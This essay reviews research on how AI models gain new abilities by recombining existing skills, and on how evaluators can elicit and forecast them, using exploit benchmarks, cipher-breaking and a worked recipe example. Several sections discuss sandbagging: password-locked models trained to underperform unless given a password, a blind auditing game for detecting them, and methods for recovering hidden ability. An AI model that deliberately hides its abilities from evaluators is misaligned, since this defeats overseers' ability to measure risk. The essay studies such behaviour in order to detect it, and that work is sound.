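In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong computer security skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own tests, including one in which models had to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

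Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws. This describes what the developers aimed for, but doesn't show whether the model repurposed circuits, combined them in a new way, built new ones, or applied general-purpose skills more reliably. Finding a flaw, fixing it and exploiting it all require a detailed understanding of what a program does, so much of the new skill may be an old one applied to a closely related task.

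*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a benchmark that divides exploit development into 16 separately checked capabilities. All the models managed the earliest stages, but only Mythos Preview often completed the whole sequence, which it did for about half of the flaws. This pattern fits the ten-part calculation, in which modest progress on each step can produce a large jump in success on the whole task. If a task had ten equally difficult steps, raising success from 1% to 50% would mean raising the reliability of each step from 63% to 93%. With 50 steps, a rise from 91% to 99% would be enough.

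Separate scores for each stage of the attack would have given some warning, since they would show models progressing before any of them completed it. But we still can't tell from these scores whether Mythos Preview became better at the individual steps or at using them together. Even if it did learn to combine the steps, they may not correspond to separate circuits, since a single circuit might contribute to many of them.

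Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models write exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). Someone extending that trend would have expected this level of performance, but several months later. The UK's AI Security Institute also judged the model a step up, in a field where performance was already rising fast. Epoch AI found it less clear how much the model had improved at discovering flaws. Reports of serious flaws rose sharply after its release, but so did spending on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked software library, the model found only one new flaw, of low severity.

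The other surprise was AI's success at solving historical ciphers. According to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, the engineer Carter Church decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He needed to know "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that people had used AI to solve most of the list since mid-September.

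Combining skills may have been important here too. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the model both transcribed the symbols from one blurry scan and broke the code, jobs normally done by different specialists. But nobody has shown that the two skills depend on circuits that had not previously worked together, and a model that reads images and solves puzzles could do one after the other.

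Church offers a simpler explanation: "What AI mostly brings is persistence". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) makes a similar point in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, which discusses a 370-year-old cipher that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved in 44 minutes, although a reader's comment links to a document disputing the solution. Schneier considers such success typical of AI's strength at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. On this view, the models apply a general-purpose skill for longer, and no component needs a new function.

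The ciphers may also have seemed harder than they were. Church told AFP that historians have more important problems to solve, so many ciphers go unexamined. If nobody has seriously tried to solve a cipher for decades, the fact that it remained unsolved is little evidence of what earlier models could have done with it. To find out when the ability emerged, researchers could give a series of older models the same scans, tools and time. If those models made steady progress before failing at the last step, the surprise would have come mainly from a lack of testing.

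### Can anyone list the uses in advance?

In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Stefano Nolfi, a researcher in evolutionary robotics, points out that many abilities of language models are only indirectly related to predicting the next word. He also discusses whether the full set of abilities these models could develop is predictable at all. An argument from biology suggests that it might not be.

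*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) argues that no law determines the course of evolution. Physicists can forecast a planet's path because they know in advance which quantities matter, such as position and momentum, and what values these could take. Laws then determine how the quantities change. In evolution, the quantities that matter keep changing, because new organisms and functions create new ways to survive. If nobody can state the possibilities beforehand, nobody can write equations for how life will evolve. The paper concludes that earlier changes enable later ones instead of causing them in the physicist's sense.

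Uses of an existing part are hard to forecast even when the part is fully understood. A biologist who knew everything about a heron's wing would still have no procedure for listing all its possible uses, and might well leave out shading the water to see fish. That use depends on sunlight, shallow water and the behaviour of fish as much as on the wing.

The argument also applies to language models, as long as it concerns the uses of outputs and not the outputs themselves. In principle, anyone could specify all of a model's possible outputs today, since 100,000 different tokens can form exactly 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens. But a list of outputs is not a list of abilities, because whether a text is useful depends on the world outside the network. For example, a program that exploits a flaw in a browser has no use until somebody writes the browser.

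Forecasters can often do without a list of possible abilities. Insurers don't know which houses will burn down next year, but they can estimate how many will. Forecasts of new abilities could likewise give rates, likely domains and rough dates. Biologists have calculated how often a metabolism that can live on one food can also live on another, and have shown that earlier mutations made citrate use more likely in one population of bacteria. In neural networks, Zhao and colleagues found that the chance of acquiring a skill can change smoothly with model size even when the performance of individual models jumps.

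These results only partly support the reply, because each depends on a list made in advance. The metabolic rates depend on which foods the researchers included, and the forecasts for networks cover tasks that someone had already named. The results show that forecasting can work even when abilities arise by chance or appear abruptly, but they don't show how often a model will acquire an ability that nobody listed.

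The two surprises of 2026 give somewhat better support for forecasting domains. Epoch AI's trend covered exploit writing in general, without listing particular exploits. Schneier had already made the point about searching and testing in connection with mathematics, and it also describes code-breaking well. However, both cases are easy to pick out in hindsight, and "searching and testing" is broad enough to fit many tasks that models still do badly.

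In a fair test, forecasters would name domains before a model's release, estimate how many new abilities evaluators will find in each, and give dates, using fixed rules for what counts as one ability. Independent evaluators would then search every domain equally hard, including those where the forecasters expected nothing, so that false alarms and missed abilities both count against the forecast. To test whether the idea of repurposing improves prediction, some forecasters could see measurements of the model's existing circuits while the others worked only from past scores.

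## How can evaluators look for abilities a model could assemble from existing parts?

If many new behaviours require only a small change to how a model uses its existing parts, a failed test gives evaluators little reassurance. It shows only that the model did not do the task with one prompt, one set of tools and one version of its weights. Evaluators also need to know how close the model is to doing the task, which they can estimate from how much help it needs.

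In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers on typical examples of the task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so without supplying the ability itself. For example, the prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

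An ability that a model could assemble from existing parts may fall just outside the definition. Perhaps no prompt brings it out, but fine-tuning on a few examples would connect the parts. Anyone who can fine-tune the model could then use the ability.

### A worked example

Evaluators can start from a task that worries them and work backwards to the skills it needs. As a harmless example, suppose a model has to read a scanned, handwritten recipe in old British units, convert the units to grams, scale the quantities for a given number of guests, and write a shopping list in whole packets. The numbers in this example are invented.

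With an ordinary prompt, the model writes a correct list for only 6% of recipes. An evaluator who stopped there might report that the model can't do the task. A more careful evaluator would test each skill alone with correct inputs, then test neighbouring skills together.

| Test | Correct | Expected from the separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 96% | |
| Convert | 94% | |
| Scale | 98% | |
| Write the list | 90% | |
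| Read and convert | 89% | 90% |
| Convert and scale | 9% | 92% |
| Scale and write | 87% | 88% |
| Read, convert and scale | 8% | 88% |
| Convert, scale and write | 8% | 83% |
| Whole task | 6% | 80% |

The last column is the product of the separate skills' success rates. All four skills work, and so do two of the three pairs. The model usually fails when it has to convert and then scale, perhaps because it scales the original ounces and never returns to the conversion. This pair accounts for almost the whole failure, since multiplying the success rates of the three pairs (0.96 × 0.09 × 0.90) gives about 8%.

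The evaluator then measures how much different kinds of help improve the result:

gap closed = (score with help − score without) / (expected score − score without)

| Help | Score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0% |
| A prompt that says to convert every quantity before scaling | 41% | 47% |
| The same prompt and a calculator | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on ten worked examples | 74% | 92% |
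| Fine-tuning on ten examples with the lists swapped between recipes | 9% | 4% |

The last row is a control. The swapped lists show the model the right format but the wrong answers, and they hardly help.

These results also show how large a safety margin the developer needs. Suppose the developer had decided to add safeguards once a model succeeds half the time. A better prompt and a calculator raise this model's score from 6%, which would look safe, to above that limit. The developer should therefore compare the limit with the model's score when it has the most help a user could plausibly provide.

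Later training could accidentally repair the weak connection. For example, post-training on spreadsheets might raise the score on the whole task from 6% to 70% while the four separate scores barely change. Evaluators should therefore repeat the tests, including the tests of pairs, after every round of training.

Models with similar component scores can also differ in ways that matter later. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on arithmetic problems with two to five steps. Some problems asked for the final result, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version learned only to work forwards, another only to work backwards, and the third learned both methods but chose between them at random. All three solved about 80% of the problems.

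The researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The mixed version eventually solved at least 95% of these, while the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%. Most of the mixed version's improvement came from learning when to use each method. Evaluators could have distinguished the three versions before this training by sampling several solutions to each problem and noting which methods appeared.

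### How much hidden ability can elicitation recover?

To test elicitation methods, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know about. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Poor examples limited the result, no matter how many the researchers used. When the researchers could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability even with poor examples, provided they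 were good enough to start from. Elicitation may therefore be least reliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test at the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to work out which two. After 160 person-hours without training the models, it had classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train them, it classified two correctly.

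Fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities much more reliably than this suggests. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought both locked models to full performance on that task, while better prompts did not do so reliably. The team still misclassified models, partly because the same training sometimes improved the normal ones. Such an improvement is a false alarm when evaluators are trying to catch deliberate underperformance, but it is useful when they are looking for abilities a model could easily gain, because it shows that an ordinary model was also close to doing better.

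Training on one task did not always help with others. One locked model underperformed on many tasks, and training it on a single worked science question also improved its results on security challenges and tic-tac-toe. The other underperformed only on the security challenges, and training it on different tasks had almost no effect on those results. Evaluators who want to know how close a model is to a worrying ability may therefore have to train it on the relevant task.

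Password-locked models are an easy case for elicitation. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that success on a model whose ability is easy to elicit may reflect a weak model rather than a strong method. Password-locked models also already contain the complete ability, whereas connecting parts that have never worked together may take more training. For example, two of Qu's models combined digit operations only after seeing 100 or 300 combined examples, so failure after ten would not show that a model cannot learn a combination.

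Evaluators can also vary how many of the model's parameters they train. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few parameters can't store much knowledge about a task, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed.

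### Can models search for abilities nobody has listed?

The procedure so far needs a task to start from. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model invent tasks for another. The first model, the scientist, receives a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new kind and writes the instructions and scoring code. It discards proposals too similar to existing tasks. The other model, the subject, attempts each remaining task several times.

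With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks in 25 broad groups, from logic puzzles to legal texts, at about $0.10 per task. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with theirs (F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were slightly too generous, and agreement fell on the tasks that reviewers found very difficult. This is a serious weakness for finding dangerous abilities, many of which would involve very difficult tasks. The search was also far from complete, since about 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds.

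Component tests could explain one of the failures the search found. GPT-4o had to reverse the word order of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It reversed and capitalised the words but left "Dog" in place. The search records this as something the model can't do, even though it can probably replace a word when that is the only instruction. Evaluators could pick out failures like this, where each step works alone, and test how much a better prompt or a few training examples would help.

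This would extend the list of tasks beyond what a human team might write, but the scientist can still propose only tasks it can describe and score.

### What changed inside the model?

Evaluators could decide where to concentrate their tests by comparing a model's internals before and after a round of training, which researchers call model diffing. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of both models with a single list of features. Each feature has one vector in the original model and another in the trained model. If a feature's vector in the original model is close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

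*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains why this can be misleading. Suppose the original model represents a recipe in ounces with two features, one for recipes and one for ounces. The crosscoder might describe the same thing in the trained model with one combined feature. Its training objective scores the two descriptions equally, so the combined feature can look new even though both models contain the same information. An audit that counted such features as new would overstate how much new machinery training had built.

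Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the small shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, and develops a method to find them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that comparing activations more directly can reveal such fine-tuning.

The choice of text matters too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared pairs of different models, such as a Llama and a Qwen model, using 100 million pairs of activations from general web text and chat. It then tested the features that seemed relevant to differences in behaviour by steering the models with them and checking for the expected effect. An auditor could do the same with two versions of one model. But a rare task might hardly appear even in that much general text, so it would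 be sensible to include the component tests and pair tests in the comparison.

Even a perfect list of a model's features could miss recombination, because training might leave two features unchanged and alter only how later layers respond to them. This may have happened with the backtracking direction in Llama. To find such a change, evaluators would have to intervene on the features in the model before and after training and compare the effects.

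Comparing a model's internal activity between runs can also help evaluators elicit hidden abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how to find attention heads involved in hiding an ability when the evaluator doesn't know the password that unlocks it. The researchers run the locked model normally, then again with the beginning of a response already written, which partly restores the ability. The differences between the two runs suggest which heads to change.

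### Did fine-tuning reveal the ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning is a powerful test, but it may give the model an ability that it did not have before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that the type of training isn't enough to tell whether the model already had the ability.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model learns from its training data. The loss on an example, measured in bits, is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. A probability of 1/32 means a loss of 5 bits, and a probability of 1/2 means a loss of 1 bit. The researchers record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

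excess description length = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and L the finished model's average loss. Suppose the loss is 5 bits on the first example, 3 on the second and 1 on all the others, and L is also 1. The differences from L add up to 4 + 2 = 6 bits. If the loss instead fell steadily from 5 bits to 1 over 1,000 examples, the average difference would be about 2 bits and the total about 2,000. Both models start and finish with the same loss, but only the second had to learn much from the data.

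Evaluators can check the measurement by training the model on random answers. The total should then be about zero, because nothing the model memorises will help with new examples. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model can learn the format of the answers quickly at the start, which may look like gaining the ability, so they recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself. Their paper supports the measure with theory and simplified examples. A small total would not prove that the ability was already there, because a new rule can be so simple that a model learns it from one or two examples.

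The recipe task can illustrate several controls that would help evaluators tell the difference. Training on swapped lists raised the score only from 6% to 9%, so learning the format explains little of the improvement. The evaluator could test units that none of the ten examples contained. If the model now handles those units in full recipes too, the examples did not teach it to convert them. The evaluator could also give the same examples to an earlier checkpoint that can't convert units. If that checkpoint improved as much, the examples probably taught the skill.

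A control that improves the score can also be informative. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviours from pretraining even when the rewards were spurious. If the rewards contain no information about which answers are right, any improvement must come from something the model could already do.

The evaluator could also ablate the original model's unit-converting components before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on ten examples no longer produced the new ability, but still did when the evaluator instead ablated similar components elsewhere, the ability would depend on the old circuit.

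For safety decisions, the resources needed to bring out an ability may matter more than whether training revealed it or taught it, since an ability that takes only ten examples is within easy reach either way. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit an ability already latent in a model, while teaching a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

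### Too many combinations, too many alarms

Evaluators can't test every combination of skills. With 100 skills and no repetition, there are 9,900 ordered pairs, 970,200 chains of three and about 94 million chains of four. Automated discovery with GPT-4o costs $0.10 per task. At that rate, creating one test for each combination would cost about $1,000 for the pairs, $97,000 for the chains of three and $9.4 million for the chains of four.

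Starting from a worrying task makes the number manageable. If the task has m steps in a fixed order, the number of single steps and unbroken chains is

m(m + 1) / 2

The four-step recipe task needs 10 tests, and a 16-step task needs 136. Evaluators would need some additional tests because real tasks often allow several routes, and a late step may depend on a much earlier one. This approach also doesn't cover tasks that nobody has named. Automated discovery can sample those tasks but not test them all.

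Component tests will also raise false alarms. In the *OMEGA* experiments, models usually failed to combine maths skills they had learned separately, so an evaluator who predicted success from the separate scores would often have been wrong. The study suggests that reinforcement learning helps models combine skills only if the skills are closely related and training develops them together.

A model's scores on the parts of a task are more useful for deciding what to test next than for declaring the model dangerous. If a model scored well on every part of a worrying task, that would justify the expense of fine-tuning it on the whole task, and only the fine-tuning result would count as evidence of the ability. Evaluators could estimate the false-alarm rate by applying the same procedure to many harmless tasks and recording how often later models could do them.

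### What do developers do now?

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to elicit dangerous abilities. Developers can prompt a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual safeguards, and give it tools. This is convenient because they can use the same model for many tests. They can also fine-tune a model on the specific dangerous task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a recent use of the helpful-only method. In tests related to biological and chemical weapons, experts generally worked with a helpful-only version that had web search and research tools. Anthropic tested snapshots from several points in training. Refusals tended to lower scores on some tests, so several published scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that version sometimes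 refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

The company also says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but it applies the safeguards for models that meet this threshold.

Removing refusals does not necessarily reveal a model's hidden abilities. When Taylor and colleagues trained their locked models to stop refusing harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities did not appear and scores on most tasks declined. They recommend that developers instead fine-tune on the task being evaluated. This isn't always practical, because there may be nobody who can write a perfect answer to an open-ended research problem, and training a reasoning model to imitate another model's answers could disrupt its own way of working.

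Anthropic also examined 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for deliberate underperformance, and generally found no sign of it that would have affected the results. Such a check can detect a model visibly holding back, but not an ability it has yet to assemble.

Safety policies leave many details of this testing unspecified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a report every three to six months on the risks of all the company's publicly deployed models, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. The policy says AI is changing too fast to specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is reasonable if new abilities are hard to list in advance, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the company has tried hard enough to elicit them.

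*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework only 25% for explaining how its assessments allow for improvements after training. Under the framework, the company may test more often if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. The paper recommends giving more detail, such as which improvements the company tried and how it forecast others. It also notes that users can often make reasoning models more capable by giving them more computation. A developer could supply much of this detail by publishing its model's scores at each level of help, as in the recipe example, and stating which scores would trigger its safeguards.
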